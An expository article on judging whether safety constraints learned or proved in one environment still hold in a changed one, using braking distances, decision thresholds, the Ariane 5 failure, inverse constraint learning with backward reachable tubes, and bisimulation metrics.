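# Deciding when inherited safety constraints still apply in a changed environment

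## The decision to keep or drop a safety constraint

A safety constraint is a rule that keeps a system out of states, or away from actions, that lead to harm. Engineers write some constraints by hand and prove others from a model of the system, and learning algorithms infer others from data. Each constraint comes from a particular setting, such as a simulator, a test track or one hospital's records. The system then operates in a slightly different setting, and someone has to decide whether the constraint still prevents harm there. Designers of robots, medical software and language-model agents all face this decision.

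In about the simplest case, a car moving at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road, with 8 m/s² of braking, it needs 400/16 = 25 m. If rain halves the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m. Reaction time adds the same distance on both roads. The halving is realistic, because *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, puts stopping distances in the wet at double the dry ones or more, and on ice at up to ten times.

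Suppose engineers tested the car on a dry track and gave it the rule "stay 25 m away from any obstacle". On a wet road, a car that follows this rule but brakes at the last permitted moment hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If the engineers had instead tested in the rain and written "stay 50 m away", the rule would be safe but wasteful on a dry road, because a lane of five-metre cars at this speed passes about 2,400 cars an hour with 25 m gaps and about 1,300 with 50 m gaps. The rule "do not hit anything" applies unchanged on both roads. None of the three rules needs to change if night falls or the owner has the car repainted, because neither affects the tyres' grip.

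Night does matter because it makes other road users harder to see, and the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* advises slowing down after dark for this reason. Its basic rule is to drive at a speed that allows stopping well within the distance seen to be clear. At 20 m/s, a driver whose headlights reach 40 m can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. This rule needs no correction for weather, but the Code's two-second gap behind the vehicle in front does. The Code advises at least doubling the gap on wet roads and leaving up to ten times the gap on ice. A machine may well be given the two-second figure without these corrections.

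### Two ways to be wrong

An inherited constraint is a safety rule that a system learned or was given, or that someone proved for it, in one environment (the source environment) and that someone relies on in a changed one (the target environment). A constraint is wrongly kept if people or systems still enforce or trust it although it no longer fits the target environment. Both car rules can fail this way, since 25 m gives false assurance in the rain and 50 m wastes road space in the dry. A constraint is wrongly dropped if someone abandons it although the change did not affect the reason for it. For example, a car might wrongly drop its 25 m rule at dusk because the camera images no longer resemble its training images. Dusk is here a superficial change, which is a change in appearance, wording or format that does not alter the causes of harm.

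*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) measures both errors in a robot planner that must pick, from 93 candidate safety rules, those that apply to a task in an unfamiliar scene. Across 150 task-and-scene pairs, the paper counts the applicable rules the planner missed (wrongly dropped) and the irrelevant rules it included (wrongly kept). It gives priority to the misses because a missed rule may leave a hazard unguarded. A model trained to predict which rules apply found more of the right ones than a search for rules whose text resembled the query, when both returned the same number of rules, but the model still missed many.

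A single fixed rule can also be too strict in some conditions and too loose in others. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained driving agents on a simulated highway merge where conditions such as traffic density and other drivers' aggressiveness could change between episodes. In the component test, with a 30% chance of change each time, the collision rate was 17.52% with no constraint, 6.72% with a fixed one, and 0.21% with a method that forecast the conditions and adjusted the required clearance. Of the five variants tested, the fixed constraint also produced the lowest reward and the largest minimum distance (27.52, against 13.78 for the full method). The most likely explanation is that it kept cars far apart when this was unnecessary and failed to do so when it was needed. The experiment does not isolate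 which condition made the fixed rule fail, and Tomashevskiy lists stronger fixed-constraint baselines as future work, so the results may overstate the advantage of forecasting. Even so, the fixed rule prevented well over half of the collisions, so dropping it would have been worse than keeping it.

### What exactly carries over

The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

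M = (S, A, P, r, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is r, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the car, the state is its speed and its gap to the obstacle, the actions are settings of the pedals, and P follows from the physics of tires on asphalt. Rain changes P, while new paint changes none of these elements.

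A cost function c(s, a) counts safety violations separately from reward, and the agent must hold the expected total under a budget ε:

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why cost is counted separately from reward. If a collision merely subtracts 100 points from the reward, an agent may still choose to collide when it expects to earn more than that elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, where the budget equals the lowest possible cost (usually zero), from soft constraints, which allow some costly runs as long as the average cost stays within the budget. Expected cost depends on P, so a driving policy that meets an inherited constraint on a dry road can exceed the budget on a wet one, even though the cost function is unchanged.

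The failure set is the set of states in which harm has already happened:

F = {s : gap ≤ 0}

F and P help explain why the three car rules behave differently. "Do not hit anything" depends only on F. "Stay 25 m away" depends on both F and P. It marks off the states from which even full braking ends in F, a region that control engineers call the backward reachable tube. Rain doesn't change F, but it moves the edge of that region from 25 m to 50 m. A rule stated in terms of the harm therefore still applies after a change in dynamics that invalidates a rule stated as a distance, a force or a speed. However, "do not hit anything" doesn't specify when the car should brake, so someone has to work that out again for each road.

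Robot researchers expect a similar ordering. According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a general rule such as avoiding humans may transfer to a new robot more readily than physical limits do. Spatial limits depend on the new robot's geometry, sensors and payload, and contact limits depend on details such as the compliance of its gripper. This ordering is a judgment about the state of the field, and no experiment directly supports it. The survey also warns that a robot can keep its skill along with an invalid safety assumption, and so continue to place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits. Good performance in the target environment is therefore weak evidence that the old constraints still fit.

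Many transfer methods assume that the difficulty doesn't arise. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reuse policies learned on source tasks for a target task with different rewards and constraints, but all the tasks share one transition function. The method can therefore handle a new destination or no-go zone, but not rain, which changes the transition function. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, and hold that constraints inferred from expert demonstrations can generalize across environments. Their opening example is a merging gap that should widen in bad weather and at high speed, and may shrink in slow, dense traffic. That constraint generalizes only if the algorithm has learned how the gap depends on the weather. An algorithm that has learned only a fixed gap, like the 25 m rule, would keep the same gap in the rain.

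The failure set can also change while the physics stays the same. *AnySafe* (2025) tested three safety filters for a robot, each built for one fixed failure region, on a new failure region that lay between two of the old ones. None of the three flagged it. An adjustable filter did, once it was given an image of the new constraint. Measuring the dynamics would not have revealed this change, because it was a change in the definition of harm.

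### A threshold for keeping

Often nobody knows whether the road is wet. Let q be the probability that the constraint still protects in the target environment, H the harm it would then prevent, and B the benefit lost by keeping it needlessly. Dropping the constraint costs qH on average, and keeping it costs (1 − q)B. So the constraint should stay when

qH > (1 − q)B, which is the same as q > B/(H + B).

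Suppose that dropping a rule that still protects causes a loss of H = 1000, and keeping one that no longer protects causes a loss of B = 1. Dropping the rule is then better only if the probability q that it still protects is below 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. At q = 1%, the average loss is 10 from dropping the rule and 0.99 from keeping it, so an operator who is 99% sure that the rule is useless should still keep it. At q = 0.05%, the average loss is 0.5 from dropping it and almost 1 from keeping it, so the operator can drop it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, and is one half when they are equal.

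The formula is old in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to find how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its side effects. Keeping a constraint corresponds to treating the patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), with the letters swapped. There, B is the benefit of treating a sick patient, which corresponds to the harm prevented here, and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) includes an example about a struggling student. Needless academic support counts as a loss of 100 and a missed dropout as a loss of 1,000, so the college should step in once the probability of dropout reaches 100/1100, about 9%.

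Lopsided stakes also determine how much evidence is needed to drop a rule. At the threshold, the odds that the constraint still protects are B to H, here 1 to 1000, so someone who starts from even odds needs observations that are 1000 times more likely if the constraint is obsolete than if it still protects. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives figures for a milder case, in which a regulator is deciding whether to release an AI model and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a failure that would occur once in 100 uses, and at least 92,097 to rule out one that would occur once in 10,000. For rare harms, a few weeks without incident in a new environment provide far too little evidence.

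### Where the threshold is too simple

The rule assumes that keeping a needless constraint does no harm beyond B. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a case where inherited rules led to the loss of a rocket. Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which would have taken 45 minutes or more, and it had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", which the board presumed meant that nobody wanted to change software that worked.

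The new rocket picked up horizontal speed much faster than the old one, and a number inside the useless routine grew too large to store in 16 bits. This caused a software error, and a safety rule required the guidance unit to shut down its processor on any error and leave the work to the backup. The rule made sense for random hardware faults, which seldom strike two units together. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. With both units off, although their hardware still worked, the rocket veered off course and broke up.

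The engineers also made the opposite error by omitting protection that Ariane 5 needed. They had identified seven variables that could overflow but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they reasoned that these had physical limits or a wide margin. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, include running no software function in flight unless the flight needs it, and allowing no sensor to stop sending its best available data.

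The formula can include the harm, K, that an obsolete constraint does by itself. The constraint should then stay when qH exceeds (1 − q)(B + K), so the threshold for q becomes (B + K)/(H + B + K). With H = 1000, B = 1 and K = 1000, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 50%. "When in doubt, keep the rule" is therefore good advice only where K is small, and K is likely to be large for shutdown rules because they take away a working function.

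Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the threshold assumes the probability and the stakes are independent, which is untrue in much of medicine. There, doctors define the disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, so the risk of that event enters the calculation twice. The same mistake is easy to make with constraints. If H already allows for how rare accidents are, q must not allow for it again, or the constraint will look less valuable than it is. It is cleaner to let q measure only the probability that the cause of harm still exists and the rule still blocks it.

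Instead of keeping or dropping the constraint, the car's designers can recalculate the distance and replace 25 m with 50 m. This is roughly what Tomashevskiy's method does when it keeps the goal of avoiding collisions fixed and lets the required clearance vary. The driver can also find out more before choosing. For icy roads, The Highway Code recommends picking a safe place and braking gently to check the grip. This test takes almost no effort and can change q a lot, but it requires a safe place to try it.

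### Where q comes from

The threshold is only as reliable as the value of q used to calculate it, and formal safety arguments often assume that the problem of getting q right is already solved. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) presents a method that adjusts its constraints as conditions change. Its argument that the resulting actions are safe assumes that the adjusted constraints correctly express the intended safety requirement in whatever context the system has detected. The paper's guarantees are explicitly conditional on this assumption, so they leave open the hard question of whether the adjusted constraints are correct.

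There are four possible ways to decide whether to keep a safety constraint in a changed environment. The first is to check whether the same actions lead to the same consequences in both environments, as bisimulation metrics do. The second is to monitor data from the target environment for signs that errors or violations are rising beyond a set tolerance. The third is to check whether the mechanism that made the constraint necessary is still at work, which is the idea behind causal invariance. The fourth is to let the agent judge where it is and which constraints apply there.

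On the last of these, Yamin and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, at least with small language models. They asked six models of roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters for the probability of an event from the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence in a fresh conversation with costs attached. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. The stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise, even though only the costs had been added. If the threshold is 0.001, a shift of that size can determine the decision by itself. In a further test, half of the problems lacked one or both of the costs, so they had no threshold. Across all the problems, including the complete ones, the models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing only 11% to 43%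 of the time.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models, and fine-tuning on the models' own stated probabilities reduced the drift to between 0.02 and 0.12. Earlier evaluations that Yamin and colleagues cite found frontier models fairly coherent. All of these tests check whether a model acts on the probability it reports, not whether that probability is correct. An agent that is consistently confident in a wrong q can therefore drop a constraint that still applies without being inconsistent.

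## An obstacle constraint moved between vehicles of different agility

The car's 25 m rule came from a formula, but many hazards have no known formula. An experienced off-road driver avoids terrain that would flip the vehicle, but would struggle to write down which slopes, surfaces and speeds are dangerous. Inverse constraint learning methods infer such a rule from recordings of someone who already follows it. Their users hope the rule will then protect other vehicles on other tasks, but that depends on what the methods learn, which often differs from what the users assumed.

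### Learning a rule from what an expert avoids

The standard method needs safe demonstrations and a known reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shortest route crosses a lower bridge. The expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge because, in the real world, there is a lion on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone will learn to cross the lower bridge and will meet the lion in the real world. An agent that compares its own plan with the expert's can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

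The detour is evidence of a constraint only because the expert gave up reward by taking it. If the reward were unknown, a preference for the upper bridge could also explain the detour. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that most methods remove the ambiguity by assuming the reward is observable.

The search for the rule is a game between two players, which runs in rounds. In the first round there is no constraint, so the policy player takes the most rewarding route. The constraint player compares this route with the expert's and forbids the part that the expert avoided. The policy player then finds the best route still allowed, and the constraint player forbids more if the two routes still differ. The game ends when the policy player reproduces the expert's behavior. If J(π, f) is the total of f that policy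 π collects in a run, and tasks k = 1, …, K have rewards rₖ but share one constraint c, the players solve

policy player: maximize J(πₖ, rₖ) subject to J(πₖ, c) ≤ δ

constraint player: choose c to maximize (1/K) Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

Here πₖᴱ is the expert's policy on task k and δ is a small allowance. The constraint player looks for the rule that penalizes the learner most heavily relative to the expert, averaged over the learner's policies from all rounds so far. In practice it is a classifier that learns to distinguish states the learner visits from those the expert visits.

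One weakness is that a rule forbidding everything the expert didn't do would also explain the data. Varied tasks reduce this problem. If a driver crosses the same forest between many starting points and destinations, the recordings cover most of the safe ground, so the unvisited areas are more likely to be dangerous.

### The region where harm is unavoidable

Suppose the expert crosses this forest and cares only about not hitting trees. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under ideal conditions the learned constraint marks the trees' backward reachable tube, which includes the trees themselves and every state from which the vehicle can no longer avoid them.

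With the trees as the failure set F, a state lies outside the tube if some way of steering keeps the vehicle out of F forever, whatever disturbances such as wind or friction do. Engineers compute the tube by giving each state a value V(s), which is the smallest margin to the obstacle that the vehicle can guarantee from there. The tube consists of the states where V is negative. For the braking car without disturbances,

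V = gap − v²/2a

For a car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, V is 40 − 25 = 15 m on the dry road and 40 − 50 = −10 m on the wet one, so the car is already in the tube on the wet road but not on the dry one.

Most vehicles have no such formula, so a numerical solver works backward in time. It starts by setting each state's value to its present margin to the obstacle. At each step, it calculates where the vehicle can move next under the best steering and the worst disturbance, and lowers the value wherever the future margin is smaller than the present one. It stops when the values no longer change. Control engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It needs F and the dynamics as inputs, whereas inverse constraint learning needs only safe demonstrations, the reward and a simulator or vehicle to train on.

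The central lemma is that an expert who maximizes some measure of performance while staying out of F has exactly the same set of best policies as one who maximizes the same measure while staying out of the whole tube. A policy that never enters F cannot enter the tube, because from there it would end up in F. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of F, because F is part of the tube. So a driver who thinks "don't hit the trees" drives just like one who thinks "don't get so close at this speed that I can't turn away", and no number of recordings of safe driving is enough to distinguish them.

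The first half of this argument assumes the disturbance is always as bad as possible. An expert who met only light winds could enter the tube and get out, and the recordings would then show part of it as safe.

The lemma leaves open which of the two rules the method picks. To answer this, Qadri and colleagues analyze one round of the game on a single task. Both the expert and the learner maximize reward plus entropy, which is a bonus for varied behavior, so they give every permitted action some probability. With no constraint yet, the learner sometimes wanders into dangerous states. The expert sometimes visits any given safe state but never enters the tube. The constraint player then chooses c to maximize

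E[log σ(c(s⁺) − c(s⁻))], with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where s⁺ is a state from the learner's runs and s⁻ one from the expert's. Apart from a constant, the best c(s) is the logarithm of how often the learner visits s divided by how often the expert does. Where both visit, this is a finite number. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so c is infinite. The states with infinite cost, which are the ones the method forbids outright, are therefore exactly the tube.

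Even apart from a perfect solver, the assumptions seem rather strong for practical purposes, though Qadri and colleagues call them fairly mild. The argument needs unlimited demonstrations, a classifier that can take any shape, a learner that can reach every state in the tube, and an expert who occasionally visits every safe state. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and a classifier may forbid those too. The method therefore recovers the tube only in the best case, and in practice it may learn a larger region.

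### Two cars and one obstacle

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a vehicle similar to a Dubins car, a simple model with a position (x, y) and a heading θ:

ẋ = (0.6 + v) cos θ + dₓ

ẏ = (0.6 + v) sin θ + d_y

θ̇ = ω

The driver chooses the turning rate ω and a speed adjustment v, which is added to the base speed of 0.6. The disturbances dₓ and d_y push the car by up to 0.6 in each direction. In the agile car, v and ω range from −1.5 to 1.5, and in the less agile one from −0.7 to 0.7. Both cars must get around a circular obstacle of radius 1.

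The tubes differ because of these limits. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest push from the disturbance, which is about 0.85 along the diagonal. It can therefore always back away when it faces the obstacle, and its tube hardly extends beyond the obstacle. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. If it comes too close while facing the obstacle, the disturbance can push it in before it has turned around, so its tube is clearly larger.

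For each car, the researchers trained an expert that was given the obstacle's position, and collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The learning algorithm was not given the position. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the car's own tube. The researchers attribute the remaining classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They used only 150 tasks because each one requires training a full policy inside the game. The experiment is small, with one obstacle and one three-dimensional vehicle model, and the comparison with the tubes is partly visual, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

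The experiment also suggests why researchers long assumed that the learned region was the failure set. Studies of inverse constraint learning commonly used agile systems, for which the tube and the obstacle are nearly the same.

### Swapping the rules

A rule learned from the less agile car is too strict for the agile one. It forbids states from which the agile car could easily escape, forcing that car to take longer detours. This is a wrongly kept constraint, like the 50 m gap on a dry road. Better planning can't fix the problem, because the planner isn't allowed to enter the forbidden states.

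A constraint learned from the agile car forbids too small a region for the less agile one. Qadri and colleagues warn that a policy training under it will probably stray into states where a collision is unavoidable. They infer both this and the detours from the shapes of the two learned regions rather than from collision counts.

However, their own lemma implies that the smaller rule can sometimes be harmless. Let C be the region learned from the agile car. It contains the obstacle and lies inside the less agile car's tube, because the less agile car cannot escape from any state that defeats the agile one:

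F ⊆ C ⊆ BRT_target(F)

A policy that keeps the less agile car out of F forever must also keep it out of its own tube, and therefore out of C. A policy that keeps the car out of C also keeps it out of F. So F, C and the full tube permit exactly the same policies, and a planner that finds the true optimum under the target dynamics reaches the same answer with any of them. On this reasoning, moving a rule from an agile vehicle to a less agile one has no drawback.

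The dry-road rule requires a gap of at least v²/16 at every speed v, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. Suppose that a planner applies this rule on the wet road, but predicts the car's motion using the reduced braking deceleration of 4 m/s². It considers a plan that starts braking from 20 m/s at a gap of 40 m, where the rule is still satisfied. The planner predicts that at a gap of 10 m the car will still be doing about 12.6 m/s, the most the rule allows there, and that it will then break the rule and hit the obstacle. The planner therefore rejects this plan and every other plan that starts braking at a gap of less than 50 m, which means it has derived the wet-road distance from the dry-road rule.

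Many safety systems don't look ahead like this. They let another controller drive and step in only at the edge of the forbidden region. On the wet road, such a filter wouldn't brake until 25 m, which is too late. The rule, car and road are the same as in the planner's case, but the filter relies on escape still being possible at the boundary, and the boundary no longer guarantees that in the rain.

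The claim that the move has no downside therefore holds only for a planner that optimizes well and models the target vehicle correctly. It fails for a last-moment filter, for a planner that still uses the old vehicle's dynamics, and for an agent that learns by trial and error on the real vehicle and may crash before it has learned to brake early. Even in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, the smaller rule slows learning. As Qadri and colleagues note, a known tube reduces the number of policies to search, so learning should need fewer samples.

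### Earlier transfers between robots and tasks

Before this result, several groups had moved learned constraints to new robots and tasks, often successfully. Most of these successes are consistent with the result, because the target robot usually learned a new policy under its own dynamics rather than using the constraint as a last-moment filter.

Anwar and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, rewarded for moving away from its starting point. Walking backward was easier than walking forward, so they forbade the region x < −3 and had their method infer this constraint from an expert. They then transferred the learned constraint to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple Point robot rewarded for circling the origin. For the Point robot, they first relearned the constraint from the Ant's x and y coordinates alone, because the other readings described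 the Ant's body. Both robots achieved expert-level performance. Using only position probably helped the transfer to the Point robot, since a constraint on position alone cannot encode how much room a particular robot needs to stop at a given speed.

Two of the comparison methods in the same experiment caused no violations on the new robots, yet those robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint altogether, even though a violation ended the run. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these methods had forbidden too much. One of the two had performed as well as the main method on the original robots. Only the lost reward revealed this wrongly kept constraint, which could not have been detected from good results in the source environment or a clean safety record in the target.

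Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, dropped the requirement that the reward be known exactly. Their method learns one overall reward from demonstrations, then attributes as much of the behavior as it can to the task and treats the rest as the constraint. In one test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and they tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Across their simulated tasks, it raised the success rate in new scenarios by up to 72% over the next best method. The tilt limit is the same for every object, but the tray's permissible acceleration varies. Success rates alone don't show whether the method learned the limit itself or the states that lead up to it.

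A different approach judges whole policies and not single states. In the method of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, each demonstrated policy becomes a list f of expected totals, for example of crashes, time off the road and speed. The method, called CoCoRL, permits any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. If a cost is a weighted sum φ·f of these totals and every demonstration stays below the limit ξ, then so does any average with weights λᵢ that add up to one:

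φ·(Σ λᵢ fᵢ) = Σ λᵢ (φ·fᵢ) ≤ ξ

This line doesn't involve the dynamics. It stays true in a changed environment as long as the same totals and limits still define safety there and someone works out the new policy's totals under the new dynamics.

The approach worked in experiments as this argument predicts. In 10 × 10 grid worlds, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints where 20% of the moves were random and applied them where none were. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe, while a comparison method that reused the demonstrated policies directly became unsafe. In a driving simulator, constraints learned at an intersection with very defensive drivers also worked among very aggressive ones, and constraints learned from left and right turns also worked for driving straight on. However, when the optimizer found no policy inside the permitted set, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection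 and earned no reward. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns.

Another comparison method in the driving experiment stored the constraint as a fixed penalty in the reward. When the task changed, this method violated the constraint much more often, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size relative to the new reward.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) reports the least successful transfers. The method draws boxes around the values seen in expert runs, such as speeds, accelerations and distances to hazards, and turns the space outside the boxes into readable rules. It then deletes rules that a learning agent rarely breaks, because these forbid only behavior that earns little reward. The researchers tested two robots, Point and the harder-to-steer Car, on two tasks. In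 Goal the robot drives to a target, and in Push it moves a box to the target. The table gives the average reward and the average number of true safety violations (the cost) for each combination.

| Rules learned from | Used on Point, Goal | Used on Point, Push | Used on Car, Goal | Used on Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
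| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

When the Point robot used Push rules for the Goal task, its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Its violations also fell, from 27.9 to 4.5, but mainly because it achieved so little. With Goal rules on the Push task, violations doubled and the reward stayed the same. A difference in agility cannot explain these results, because the robot's dynamics hadn't changed. More likely, the experts on the two tasks had different reasons to move around and so left different safe states unvisited. A learned rule can therefore depend on the source task as well as the source vehicle, and checking only whether the dynamics match would miss this.

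Changing the robot did less damage than changing the task, but the results don't follow the pattern that Qadri and colleagues describe. If the Car counts as the less agile robot, its rules should have been too strict for the Point robot. Instead, the Point robot committed more violations under the Car's rules (41.0) than under its own (27.9), while the Car lost two thirds of its reward under the Point robot's rules. But the experiment isn't a clean test of the theory, because the theory assumes safe demonstrations and the expert runs contained many violations.

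### Learning under several dynamics

Qadri and colleagues suggest a remedy but leave it to future work. Experts would demonstrate the same task with several different vehicles, the method would learn one constraint for each, and the final constraint would forbid only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. Every tube contains the obstacle, so their intersection does too, and it should exclude anything specific to a single vehicle. Causally invariant rewards rest on the related idea of keeping only what holds across environments.

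With ideal learning, the intersection equals the obstacle only if, for every state outside the obstacle, at least one vehicle can escape. If the vehicles differ only in agility, their tubes are nested, and the intersection is the tube of the most agile vehicle. For example, intersecting the dry-road and wet-road braking rules gives the dry-road rule. Recording only the most agile vehicle would therefore give the same result with fewer demonstrations. The intersection helps more when the vehicles have different strengths. If one brakes hard but turns slowly and the other does the reverse, each can escape from states that trap the other.

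The intersection is also dangerous to use as a filter on its own, because it is the most permissive rule that the data support. Someone first needs to compute the target vehicle's tube around it. By the same reasoning as before, this gives exactly the right tube whenever the intersection lies inside the target's own tube, even if the intersection is still larger than the obstacle. A team that cannot do this computation would be safer forbidding every state that any of the learned constraints forbids. This protects any vehicle at least as agile as one of the source vehicles, but it makes detours longer.

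Learning errors can also remove dangerous states from the intersection, because a state drops out as soon as one classifier wrongly marks it as safe. If each classifier missed a given dangerous state with a probability of 5%, and the errors were independent, the intersection would lose that state with a probability of 23% for five classifiers and 40% for ten. Real errors would probably overlap, since all the experts may leave similar gaps, so the loss might be smaller, but adding vehicles still does not necessarily help.

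The choice of dynamics therefore matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this choice for rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an expert is trying to achieve from its actions, and demonstrations in one environment usually leave part of the reward undetermined. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly collects a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

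In one test, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten environments and then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. When the ten environments differed unevenly, the loss (multiplied by 100) was 24.4 after learning from a single environment, 19.6 after cycling through all ten, and 12.6 after choosing actively from the start. When they differed about equally, the figures were 18.2, 3.2 and 2.9. Variety helped in both cases, but active choice made a large difference only when some environments were more informative than others. In another test, with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that no reachable square was worth more than the others.

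These results don't carry over directly to hard constraints. The theory covers small, finite environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an expert under a hard constraint never enters the forbidden states. But the guarantee for new environments includes a term for whatever none of the available environments can reveal, and no number of further demonstrations reduces it. The counterpart for constraints is probably the set of states outside the obstacle but inside every source vehicle's tube. These states matter only if the target vehicle can escape from them when none of the source vehicles could. At 20 m/s, for example, the dry-road and wet-road demonstrations both rule out gaps below 25 m. A new car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 20 m, but no recording of the other two can show that gaps between 20 and 25 m are safe for it.

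## Reusing a grid-world policy by behavioral distance

The dry and wet roads were easy to compare because they differed in a single number, the braking deceleration. Most environments differ in many ways, so engineers would like a measure of distance between them that is small when old behavior will still work and large when it won't. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) tested such a distance on grid worlds, in which an agent moves from cell to cell toward a goal. They computed a policy for a small task and used the distance to decide which of its actions to reuse in a larger one.

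Castro and Precup measure distance with a behavioral metric, which compares states by what follows from them and ignores how they look. Their work concerned reward, not safety, but deciding whether a constraint still fits a new environment is much the same problem.

### From identical behavior to a distance

The strictest form of behavioral similarity is bisimulation, which comes from the theory of concurrent computer processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of mutually bisimilar states. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) illustrates this with a grid world and an exact copy stacked on top of it. With each move, the agent has a 50% chance of jumping to the other level. The copy doubles the number of states, but each cell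 is bisimilar to its copy, so an agent that ignores the level loses no reward. The cells would still be bisimilar if the upper level were painted red, because bisimulation disregards changes that don't affect rewards or transitions.

However, bisimulation demands exact equality. If a robot slips 10% of the time in one cell and 10.1% of the time in its copy, the cells are not bisimilar, and probabilities that engineers estimate from data will almost never match exactly. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

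d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The first term compares immediate rewards, and the second compares where the action leads. The weights c_R and c_T set how much each term counts, with c_T below 1. Because the distance takes the maximum over actions, the action on which the two states differ most determines it.

The Wasserstein distance W_d measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving an amount p of probability from state x to state y adds p × d(x, y), and W_d is the smallest possible total. Suppose an action taken from one state leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and into a pit with probability 0.1, while from another state the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.2 of the probability from the goal to the pit. If the goal and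 the pit are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. If the pit were instead a harmless cell at distance 0.05 from the goal, it would be 0.01. A measure based only on how much probability differs would be 0.2 in both cases.

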